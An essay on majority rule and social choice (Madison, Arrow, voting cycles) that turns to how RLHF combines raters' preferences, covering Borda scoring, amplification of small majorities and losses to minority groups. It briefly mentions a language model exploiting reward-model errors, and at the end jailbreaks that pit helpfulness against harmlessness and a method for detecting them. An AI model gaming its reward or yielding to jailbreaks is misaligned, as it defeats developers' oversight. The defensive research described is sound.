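The more issues people vote on, the more it matters whether the same people are in the majority each time. If ten unrelated issues each have a 60 percent majority, only about one person in 10,000 loses all ten votes. If the same 60 percent are in the majority every time, the other 40 percent lose all ten.

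Even when the majority changes from issue to issue, most people can lose most of the votes. In *Complexities of Majority Voting*, Miller describes this paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976. Suppose five people vote on three issues. Two of them win every time, and a different one of the other three joins them on each issue. Every vote is three to two, but three of the five people lose two of the three votes. They still do better than a permanent minority, which never wins.

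### Dividing a dollar

A majority of 51 loses control if one member changes sides, so the 50 people in the minority have a strong reason to win someone over. Their success depends on what they can offer.

Humphreys uses a game in which three people divide a dollar, and any two who agree on a division can impose it. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that Ana gets 60 cents and Ben gets 40. Carla, who gets nothing, can offer Ben 60 cents and keep 40 for herself, which both of them prefer. Ana can then offer Carla 60 cents and keep 40. Ben can then offer Ana 60 cents and keep 40, which returns them to the first division.

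An equal split doesn't end the bargaining either, because any two people can take the third person's share and divide it between them. The "core" of a game is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members by acting alone, and in this game it is empty. Any pair can take the whole dollar, so a division in the core would have to give every pair at least a dollar. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least $3. That sum counts each person twice, so the three shares would have to total at least $1.50, but there is only one dollar.

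The three divisions that Ana, Ben and Carla go through form a Condorcet cycle. A majority prefers each one to the one before, and the rankings have the same pattern as the three councillors' rankings of the park, the library and the road.

Nobody in this game has to lose permanently, as long as people can break their agreements. Humphreys stresses that results in games like this depend heavily on which agreements an outside authority will enforce. If Ana and Ben could sign an unbreakable contract to vote together on every future dollar, they would be a binding bloc with a permanent majority, and Carla would get nothing, however much she offered.

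Requiring unanimity wouldn't necessarily help Carla. If the existing division gives her nothing, either Ana or Ben can block any change to it. Unanimity protects people who already have a share. Majority rule gives Carla a chance to gain a share, but she can also lose a fair share once she has one.

### Why cycles can protect losers

Social choice theorists have often treated cycles as a defect of majority rule. Pluralist scholars thought a democracy was most secure when its divisions cut across one another, so that your opponent on one issue might be your ally on the next. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, pointed out that these are essentially the patterns of preference that lead to cycles, so the two groups had reached almost opposite conclusions about them.

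He argued that this kind of instability is good for a democracy. If no outcome can beat all the others, today's losers have a chance to form a new majority, which gives them a reason to keep taking part. Grofman and Uhlaner make this seem less paradoxical by separating several meanings of "stability". A political system can be stable in the sense that people generally accept its rules, even while its decisions keep changing.

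Cycles and permanent losers cannot occur together. Suppose Dan is on the losing side of every comparison between the available options. Then the majority's ranking is the reverse of Dan's. Dan's ranking has no cycles, so the majority's has none either. A cycle is also impossible if Dan is always on the winning side, because the majority's ranking is then the same as his.

People can also avoid permanent defeat without a cycle. When Carla ranked the library second, the library beat both rivals, but Ana and Carla each still won at least one of the three comparisons.

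When there are several issues, losers can also form what the economist Anthony Downs described as a coalition of minorities. Suppose Ana and Ben want to close a night market, and Ana and Carla want to ban dogs from the park. In separate votes, the market closes and dogs are banned. But suppose Carla cares more about the market, while Ben cares more about his dog. Both would rather keep the market and allow dogs than close the market and ban dogs, so they can agree to outvote Ana on both issues. Their deal is unstable too, because Ana and Ben would both prefer to close the market and still allow dogs.

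In his 1992 paper, Miller gives a formula for when such a coalition can win. With a 60 percent majority on each of two issues, it can never win if both majorities are the same people. If the issues are unrelated, 48 percent of voters are in the majority on one issue and the minority on the other, and the coalition wins only if about 71 percent of them care more about the issue on which they are in the minority. Even if the two majorities overlap as little as possible, the coalition needs 62.5 percent of such voters.

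Divisions that cut across one another therefore make these deals possible without making them likely. Clear cases of cycles also seem rare in practice. But the more even spread of wins doesn't depend on cycles or deals, and it is probably the stronger part of Miller's case.

### Madison's large republic

James Madison addressed a similar problem in *The Federalist 10* (1787), which defended the proposed US Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, whose shared passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or the lasting interests of the community. Because a majority can be a faction, counting votes accurately does not protect against one. If a law concerns private debts, creditors and debtors are both judges in their own case, and the larger group will probably win. When a majority sets taxes, it saves every shilling that it makes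 the minority pay instead.

Madison considered two ways to get rid of factions and rejected both. He thought that abolishing liberty would do more harm than factions did, and that giving everyone the same opinions and interests was impossible. He looked instead for ways to limit the harm. He thought minority factions were the easier problem because the majority could vote them down. This assumes that everyone else votes freely, since three people out of nine can still win if they control a bloc of five whose members must vote together.

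Madison's remedy for majority factions was a large country. He argued that a larger country contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing the rest. If its members do share one, they will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. He added that people with dishonourable plans trust one another less when more people have to agree.

For example, suppose there are five districts of equal size and five interests, such as farming, fishing and mining. In each district, a different interest has 60 percent of the people and the other four have 10 percent each, so every district has a permanent majority. If the districts unite, each interest has only 20 percent of the whole, and at least three interests must join to form a majority.

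A larger union doesn't help if the same group has a majority in every district. If farmers were 60 percent of every district, they would be 60 percent of the union as well. It also doesn't help if three of the five interests form a lasting alliance, since together they could outvote the other two every time.

Madison also hoped that elected representatives would judge the public good better than the people themselves. He thought a large republic would choose better representatives because it would have more suitable candidates for each seat and corrupt candidates would find it harder to fool a large electorate. But he admitted representation could have the opposite effect if people with "factious tempers" or "sinister designs" won votes by intrigue and then betrayed the voters.

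### When partisanship defeats Madison's remedy

American national politics has come to cover many more issues over the past 75 years, but polarisation has worsened. *Interindividual cooperation mediated by partisanship complicates Madison's cure for "mischiefs of faction"* (Kawakatsu, Lelkes and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people's opinions may have become so closely tied to their parties that, in effect, only one or two issues are left.

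To study how this could happen, they simulated 40 people, split equally between two parties that nobody could leave. There were up to three issues. Everyone cared about the same number of issues, though not necessarily the same ones, and took a liberal or conservative position on each. Pairs of people met once for every issue they both cared about, and each could help the other at some loss to themselves. Some people helped everybody, some helped nobody, some helped only those who agreed with them, and some helped only those who disagreed.

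After each round, one person could copy someone else's opinions and behaviour, with a slight preference for people who had done well. They always copied a role model who belonged to their own party, but copied one from the other party only with probability 1 − p, where p is the strength of partisan bias. Occasionally, someone picked a new set of issues at random instead of copying the role model's, and then took their own party's side on them with probability p.

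When bias was not too high, the results supported Madison. With more issues available, members of the same party disagreed more, so neither party could vote as a bloc. It helped even more if each person cared about fewer issues.

Higher bias made members of each party more alike and the two parties more different. Most of this change came between p = 0.75 and p = 1, so even fairly little copying across party lines prevented much of the polarisation. At p = 1, people helped one another more if they rarely explored new issues. This extra help would give them little reason to become less partisan, even though their society was more divided.

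The model is only a partial test of Madison's argument, because nobody votes in it and neither party is a majority. Some of the polarisation at p = 1 also follows directly from the assumptions, since people who explore new issues then always take their party's side. The simulations do show one way a society could have many issues and still divide along a single line, so Madison's remedy needs interests that stay separate as well as numerous.

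### Arrow's theorem and shrinking groups

Could a better voting rule avoid cycles without handing control to a few people? In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under certain conditions, it could not. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking. He required the rule to meet two further conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
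- Independence: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that, with a finite number of voters, any such rule makes one person a dictator. Whenever that person prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places that option higher, whatever everyone else wants.

One proof of this uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking follows its members whenever they all rank two options the same way, even if everyone else disagrees. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group.

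Take a decisive group and split it into two parts, the Reds and the Blues. Everyone outside it is a Green. Now give them the rankings that the three councillors had:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | park | library | road |
| Blues | library | road | park |
| Greens | road | park | library |

The Reds and Blues all prefer the library to the road, so the collective ranking must put the library above the road. There are then two possibilities for the park:

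- The park is above the road. Only the Reds wanted that, so they have prevailed against everyone else.
- The park is level with the road or below it. Then it must also be below the library, which only the Blues wanted. In this case the Blues have prevailed against everyone else.

A group is decisive if it can win even one comparison when everyone else disagrees. Suppose the Reds get the park ranked above the road when everyone else wants the reverse. Now let the Reds rank the park first, the road second and the library third, while everyone else puts the road first. The collective ranking still puts the park above the road, and by unanimity it puts the road above the library. It must therefore put the park above the library, however the Blues and Greens rank those two. By independence, the Reds must then always get their way between the park and the library. Similar steps cover every other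 pair.

Either the Reds or the Blues are therefore decisive. The same argument applies to the decisive group, so if you keep dividing it, you eventually reach a single decisive person.

This conclusion doesn't apply to majority rule, because majority rule doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Any two of the three councillors are decisive together, but none is decisive alone, and the result is a cycle.

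The groups in Arrow's proof shrink because of what his conditions imply about a voting rule. Nobody makes an agreement or changes their vote, unlike in the nested blocs where two people controlled a group of nine. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect people to form blocs or small factions to take over real majorities.

Arrow's theorem doesn't explain permanent minorities. If 51 people share the same ranking of the options and the other 50 always oppose them, majority rule produces the ranking of the 51. That ranking is consistent, so Arrow's problem doesn't arise, but the other 50 lose every vote.

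Arrow's theorem applies to more than voting procedures. Grofman and Feld thought that it didn't undermine the idea of a common good, because a vote reflects the common good only imperfectly. Estlund replied that the common good is presumably some combination of individual interests, so the theorem applies to it too if we can express those interests as rankings. He added that we might reject the theorem's requirement that the rule work for every possible set of rankings. Perhaps some people's interests conflict so badly that they don't form a political community and so have no common good.

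### Is this only a problem of fairness?

You could reply that nothing is wrong with how majority rule adds up votes here, even though the same 50 people always lose. Everyone voted as they wished, the count was accurate, and spreading the wins more evenly wouldn't have raised the average. On this view, the 50 may still have a complaint about fairness, and perhaps a claim to some share of the decisions.

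Much of this is right, at least when every issue matters equally to everyone.

But sometimes the losers have far more at stake, like the neighbours who opposed the late-night bar. If people divided differently on different issues, the neighbours might win that vote by giving up something they cared about less. The 50 have nothing to trade, because the 51 already win every vote without them. A single fixed division therefore removes one way for people to show how much they care, which makes it a problem for aggregation as well as fairness.

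The reply also needs changing if votes are judgments. In that case, being outvoted does not in itself wrong anyone, and Rousseau's losing citizen has only made a mistake. But independent judges wouldn't split along the same line on every question. If the same 51 people always agree about roads, schools and taxes, and the same 50 always disagree with them, a shared interest, loyalty or source of information is probably shaping their votes. The 101 votes may reflect little more than two opinions, which would make the majority's verdict weak evidence of the right answer, whether or not it is unfair.

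Not every permanent minority is treated unfairly. If a minority of 50 lost every vote because they kept proposing to seize the property of the majority of 51, they would be a minority faction in Madison's sense, and he would have wanted them to lose.

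## How does AI training combine the preferences of many people?

AI companies face a similar problem when they train a chatbot, because people disagree about which answers are good and the company has to turn their choices into a single model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The mathematics of RLHF implies a voting rule, though its designers didn't set out to choose one.

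### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write fluent text, usually because its developers have trained it on examples of good answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a drink, where one answer suggests coffee and the other tea.

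The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, r. They usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

Pr(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that 73 percent of raters will prefer A, and if A's score is higher by 3, it predicts 95 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A neural network computes the scores, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

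Finally, the developers train the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. The reward model only approximates what raters like, and a language model that pursues its scores too hard can end up exploiting its mistakes. To limit this, the developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − (1/s) × drift

Drift is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the new model gives. The number s is the optimisation strength. A larger s weakens the penalty and lets the model move further from where it started.

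The Bradley-Terry formula treats all the raters as one person whose choices sometimes vary. If 70 percent of choices favour tea, the formula can't distinguish a population that leans mildly towards tea from two groups with firm, opposite tastes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) says that the reward model describes a "mythical user". *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the rater's identity as hidden context, because it affects the choice but the reward model never receives it. RLHF is therefore anonymous in May's sense, and it can't give less weight to correlated votes.

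### How much do developers still rely on human comparisons?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of current AI alignment and reports that all the leading labs use it. The company statements the paper cites concern older systems, such as Google's Bard, so they are weak evidence about the newest models. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data, and says that OpenAI's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. This description is consistent with either heavy or light use of human comparisons.

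Developers can also get rewards from other sources. If a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, a computer can grade it. Developers can write down principles and have an AI model judge answers by them. Anthropic's Claude models have a written constitution, which includes hard constraints that they must follow even if they consider them unethical. *C2* (2026) describes a recent move towards rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer.

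These methods still combine preferences at some stage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views about which principles matter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading AI models score each answer against a rubric, and the developers keep the median score for each criterion, which is a kind of vote. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates rubrics from pairwise preferences and checks that each rubric supports the original choice, so raters' comparisons can still shape the reward after written criteria have replaced them.

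Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight the leading developers now give to pooled human comparisons. These comparisons probably matter most for advice, tone and contested questions, where no program can check the answer.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. If P(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z, the Borda score of y is the average of P(y, z) over all answers z, with y's comparison with itself counted as half a win. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by this score when there is one prompt and a fixed list of answers, each pair of answers comes up equally often, and the fit is unrestricted, meaning that it can give each answer any score.

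The best fit minimises the sum of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)] = 0, summing over every answer z

The first term is the share of raters that the model predicts will prefer y to z, and the second is the actual share. For each answer, the average predicted share must therefore equal the average actual share, which is the answer's Borda score:

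Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). f is the same for every answer and always increases with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues stated the result for RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that training can amount to a Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

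### Fifty-one raters against forty-nine

Suppose 51 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A gets 102 points, B gets 149 and C gets 49. B wins, although a majority prefers A to B.

The unrestricted fit gives B a score of about 0.71, A a score of 0 and C a score of −0.80. Its predictions are quite far from what the raters said:

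| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51% | 33% |
| A and C | 51% | 69% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

The model's predictions only have to match the average win rates. B wins 49 percent of its comparisons with A and 100 percent of those with C, an average of 74.5 percent. The model predicts 67 and 82 percent, which have the same average.

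According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects first reduce each comparison to its majority label and treat the minority's choices as noise. The data then record only that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. An answer's average win rate becomes the share of head-to-head contests it wins, so the same proof now produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by that number. A comes first with two wins, B has one and C has none. (Since A never loses, its best-fitting score would be infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of the proof adds a small penalty for large scores, which keeps them finite without changing the order.)

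Under majority labeling, the 51 raters who agree decide every pair, so the labels would be the same whatever the other 49 preferred. If the raters divide the same way on prompt after prompt, the 49 become a permanent minority in the training data.

Borda gives the 49 some influence, but some people object to its results. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins under Borda by 7 points to 6 for blue, which the paper calls counterintuitive because three of the five put blue first. But everybody ranks red first or second, and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and mention the classic criticism that it can favour bland ones. We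 can't tell from rankings alone which colour is the better choice, because they don't show how much anyone cares.

B's victory over A may not be a compromise. Suppose C is a clumsier paraphrase of B. The rankings still make sense, because the 51 prefer A to either version, the 49 prefer either version to A, and everyone prefers the better wording. If raters compared only A and B, A would win by 51 to 49. B wins only because the list includes a worse copy of it. Language models often produce near-copies, and Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that standard Bradley-Terry fitting is not robust to them. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone has to decide what counts as close.

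The 51 can also defeat B by agreeing to report the ranking A, C, B. A then has 102 points, C has 100 and B has 98, so A wins under Borda too. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda is known to give people a reason to misreport in this way. Here it takes a bloc of at least 48 of the 51, because each false report takes only one point from B, which starts 47 points ahead of A. The plan is also risky, because if three of the 49 respond by putting C ahead of B, C wins with 103 points, although all 100 raters prefer B to C.

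### When answers can't have independent scores

Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer below another that every rater considers worse. This can happen because getting that pair wrong lets the model fit many other comparisons better. A fit that sets each answer's score separately can't make this mistake, because it ranks answers by Borda score, and an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score.

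A reward model cannot fit a Condorcet cycle exactly, even when its features distinguish all the answers. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, imagine three answers that form a cycle like the three councillors' options, with two thirds of raters preferring the winner of each comparison. To match these shares, each answer's score would have to exceed the score of the answer it beats by log 2, or about 0.69. But the score differences around a loop must add up to zero, and these add up to 2.08. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

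Richer features let a reward model distinguish more answers, but they can also reveal more cycles that no set of scores can fit. Dong and colleagues tested this on three sets of real preference data and found that the total error was often lowest with features of intermediate richness. The Borda result therefore describes an ideal case, and actual reward models can differ from it.

### How training enlarges a small majority

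Once the reward model has scored the answers, the training step can make a small majority look like a near-consensus. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability after training. Raising p(y) slightly adds to the average reward at a rate of r(y) and to the penalty at a rate of (1/s)(log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1). At the best solution, the difference between these rates must be the same for every answer, or the model could gain by shifting probability from one answer to another. It follows that

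p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × e^(s × r(y))

With two answers, training therefore multiplies the starting odds by e^(s × gap), where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

Suppose raters split 55 to 45. The reward gap is log(55/45), or about 0.2. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, a strength of 1 reproduces the raters' split exactly. A strength of 10 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so the trained model gives the majority's answer 88 percent of the time and the other answer 12 percent. The table shows how often the model gives the majority's answer at different strengths:

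| Raters' split | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Xiao and colleagues ran experiments with penalties equivalent to strengths of 1, 2 and 10, so a strength of 10 is plausible. Without a penalty, the best solution is to give the higher-scoring answer every time, even if raters split 51 to 49.

Training can favor an answer that most raters don't prefer. In the example with three answers, B leads A by 0.71 under the unrestricted fit. With equal starting odds and a strength of 10, the trained model would be more than 1,000 times as likely to give B as A, although 51 of the 100 raters prefer A.

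Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where minority preferences have almost no effect on a model's answers. They stress that the starting model can cause this even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose raters split 55 to 45 between two answers, but the starting model gives the majority's answer only 10 percent of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, training raises this to only 12 percent. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting behavior, so it still usually gives the answer that most raters like less.

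Starting odds may often be this lopsided. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with the language model Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's predictions for the same pairs were much less extreme. One possible reason for the lopsided odds is length. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives each word in turn, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one.

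A different penalty encourages variety among answers that the starting model considers reasonably likely. At a strength of 1, it reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's predicted splits by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B, both small models by current standards.

Whether amplification does harm depends on the kind of question the raters were answering. If 55 percent of a large group of independent raters think a calculation is correct and the rest think it is wrong, Condorcet's theorem suggests trusting the majority. A model would be worse if it repeated the minority's mistake 45 percent of the time. But if the question is how strict parents should be, a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer leaves out a view that almost half the raters hold.

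### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfectly fitted reward model can fail to capture how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but students who depend on the money may never hear about it. As in the vote on the late-night bar, the majority prevails even though the minority has much more at stake.

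People who barely care should choose almost at random, while people with strong feelings should choose consistently. But if each rater makes only one comparison, the combined data don't reveal this difference. Halpern and colleagues point out that an even split could come from a population that is entirely indifferent, or from two equal groups with strong and opposite preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people choose the answer they like more, no method can always rank answers by average welfare from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

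They also found conditions under which the ordinary fit does rank answers by average welfare. Roughly, people's departures from the average must behave like random noise, independent between answers and equally large for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition because users differ much more about the grant than about other advice. A bloc can also break it if its members depart from the average in the same direction on many related answers.

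### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the lost welfare with a number called distortion. They divide the highest average welfare any model could achieve by the average welfare the trained model achieves, and take the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the trained model gives users half the average welfare that was possible.

In the model, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by a Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own values. They choose x over y with probability σ(b × (value of x − value of y)), where b measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time if b = 5, but only 73 percent of the time if b = 1.

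The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a small group with intense preferences. In an example with b = 5 and a long list of answers, about 20 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and everything else at about 0.1. The majority's mild dislike of the special answer exactly balances the minority's strong support, so every comparison between two answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer has an average value of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but the data don't show which answer is special. Any method has to guess, and on a long list it will nearly always guess wrong, which gives a distortion of about 2.5.

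This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. Near zero, each unit of difference in value changes the probability of a choice by b/4. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the average change is only σ(b) − 1/2. Weak preferences therefore have more effect, for their size, than strong ones. The ratio of these two rates is the lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for any method that gets one comparison per person:

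distortion ≥ (b/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵇ)/(1 − e⁻ᵇ)

For large b this is about b/2. It applies however many people take part. How close a method can get to this bound depends on how it combines the comparisons:

| Method | Worst-case distortion when b is large |
|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per person | at least about b/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about b/2 |
| RLHF with no limit on drift (Borda) | at least about b, and at most about b²/4 |
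| RLHF with a limit on drift | can grow exponentially with b |

Nash learning, which looks for a random mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, does as well as any method can by this measure.

The exponential result for RLHF needs unusual circumstances. Suppose b = 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. Two people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and the other answers at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, which almost always wins, but Y loses slightly less often than X because two people prefer it to Z, so Y gets a higher reward than X. If the starting model almost never gives Z and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to, training will favour Y over X, although X is worth about 500 times as much to the average person.

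For this to happen, raters must rarely compare X with Y, and most of their comparisons must involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. In standard RLHF, the starting model generates the answers being compared. Gölz and colleagues know that the distortion can reach about b in that case, but not how much worse it can get. The exponential result is therefore more a warning about how developers choose which answers to compare than about ordinary RLHF.

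Losses in practice may be much smaller than these worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with ratings it had held back. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning one fixed mix of coffees could have given that group 28 percent more welfare. A method that could choose different mixes for different groups reduced this to 1.08. Even a rule with the best possible guarantee for the whole population can therefore serve one group noticeably worse, and some questions matter far more to people than which coffee they get.

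## What happens when the people who rate AI answers fall into groups?

Pooled training can favour one group of raters over another only if raters fall into groups. Raters who share a culture or a political outlook may like the same answers. Raters who follow the same written instructions or work for the same employer share a common influence, as do labels that all come from one AI model. Raters could also agree to all give the same ratings, which would make them a binding bloc.

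Such agreements seem less likely among raters than among voters. Voters can meet, campaign and make deals, and they have to live with the result. Companies and researchers usually recruit raters online and pay them by the hour or the task. The raters work alone and may never use the finished model. Participants in Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues' study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes.

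Raters also rarely vote on the same question. The PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they mostly rated different answers. A group of raters has influence because the reward model applies what it learns from their ratings to prompts that other people write.

### Do ratings follow group lines?

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer on a sliding scale. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values or controversial subjects, on which they expected people to disagree.

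People's backgrounds predicted some of what they talked about. When the researchers related topics to gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion, 11 percent of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A reward model trained on these conversations would learn about abortion disproportionately from Americans.

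Ratings varied by region as well. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional differences may be noise.

The researchers then let random groups of Americans choose one model for everybody, and measured how well the choice suited other people. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people did better than representative groups for the whole population, but worse for non-white people. No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one had a 45 percent chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three others picked at random.

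These results show that it matters who does the rating, but they don't show that people from the same background rate as a bloc. Participants from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, and individuals still disagreed about the answers. Few other datasets could show whether such blocs exist, because most include little information about their raters. This is why *PRISM* is still used, for instance in *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned for individual users.

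A newer dataset, Community Alignment, has enough ratings per person to estimate individual preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used it to describe the taste in AI answers of each of 2,387 raters with 15 numbers. They found that people often wanted opposite things, whereas in data on kidney allocation and food donations people mostly wanted the same things to different degrees. They also calculated that training one model on everyone's pooled ratings would leave some raters worse off than if the model chose between answers at random. These raters needn't belong to any recognisable group. The calculation depends on how well 15 numbers can describe a person's taste.

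### When one reward model serves two groups

Suppose a group supplies a share η of the feedback and prefers one answer to another with probability p, while everyone else prefers it with probability q. The pooled probability is then ηp + (1 − η)q. This differs from the group's own preference by (1 − η) × |p − q|, so a smaller group is further from the pooled result. If 20 percent of raters choose the shorter of two answers 90 percent of the time and the rest choose it 30 percent of the time, the pooled figure is 42 percent, which is 12 points from the majority's rate and 48 points from the minority's.

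Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, extended this reasoning to the trained model. They proved that a model trained with a single reward falls short of the best model for a particular group by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall also contains the factor 1 − η, and it rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive. What they call an impossibility result shows only that one model can't be ideal for groups that want different things. It doesn't show that some other single model would treat the groups more fairly.

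Another experiment used film reviews. The majority preferred a positive tone and hardly cared about length, while the minority preferred short reviews and hardly cared about tone. A model trained on the pooled preferences produced very positive text but did not keep it short.

This is a little surprising, because a short, positive review would have pleased everyone. The majority didn't care about length, so the minority's ratings should have given short reviews slightly higher scores. Perhaps that advantage had little effect compared with the much larger reward for a positive tone.

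Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons. A third of the raters liked concise answers, a third liked detailed ones and a third liked technical or formal ones. They trained one reward model on everybody's comparisons, and then trained separate models after sorting the comparisons into three clusters. The table shows how often the models agreed with raters they had not been trained on:

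| Group | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Best served by the pooled model | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

All three groups had 20 raters, although the paper calls the best-served group the majority. The experiment therefore shows that conflicting tastes can interfere with one another, not that a large group outvotes a small one. The pooled model also agreed with raters less than half the time overall, which is worse than a coin toss, so it may have learned little of use to anyone. The test included only 15 of the 60 simulated raters.

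Small groups may also be at a disadvantage because they supply less data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that giving each group its own reward model and training for the worst-off group works poorly when that group is a minority. Learning traits that the groups' ratings had in common raised the win rate by up to 20 percent. *PAFO* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which developers train a reward model on everyone's data and then continue training it on the minority's.

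None of this measures how much real minorities lose with current chatbots. In theory, they are likely to lose wherever groups want different things, but how much they lose depends on how distinct the groups are, and the PRISM results suggest that demographic groups overlap a good deal.

### Raters who follow different instructions

A company can also create groups by giving raters different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from Anthropic that combines two sets of comparisons. Raters had to prefer helpful and honest answers in one set, and answers that didn't comply with harmful requests in the other.

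Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. A rater with the first instruction might prefer clear directions, while a rater with the second might prefer a refusal. They might have agreed if they had received the same instruction. The reward model isn't given the instruction each rater received, just as it isn't given the rater's identity.

Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. These ranges could be used to detect where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, even though the comparisons weren't labeled by goal. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, often work by setting these two goals against each other. When the researchers marked down answers with very uncertain scores, the model ranked jailbroken answers above safe ones much less often.

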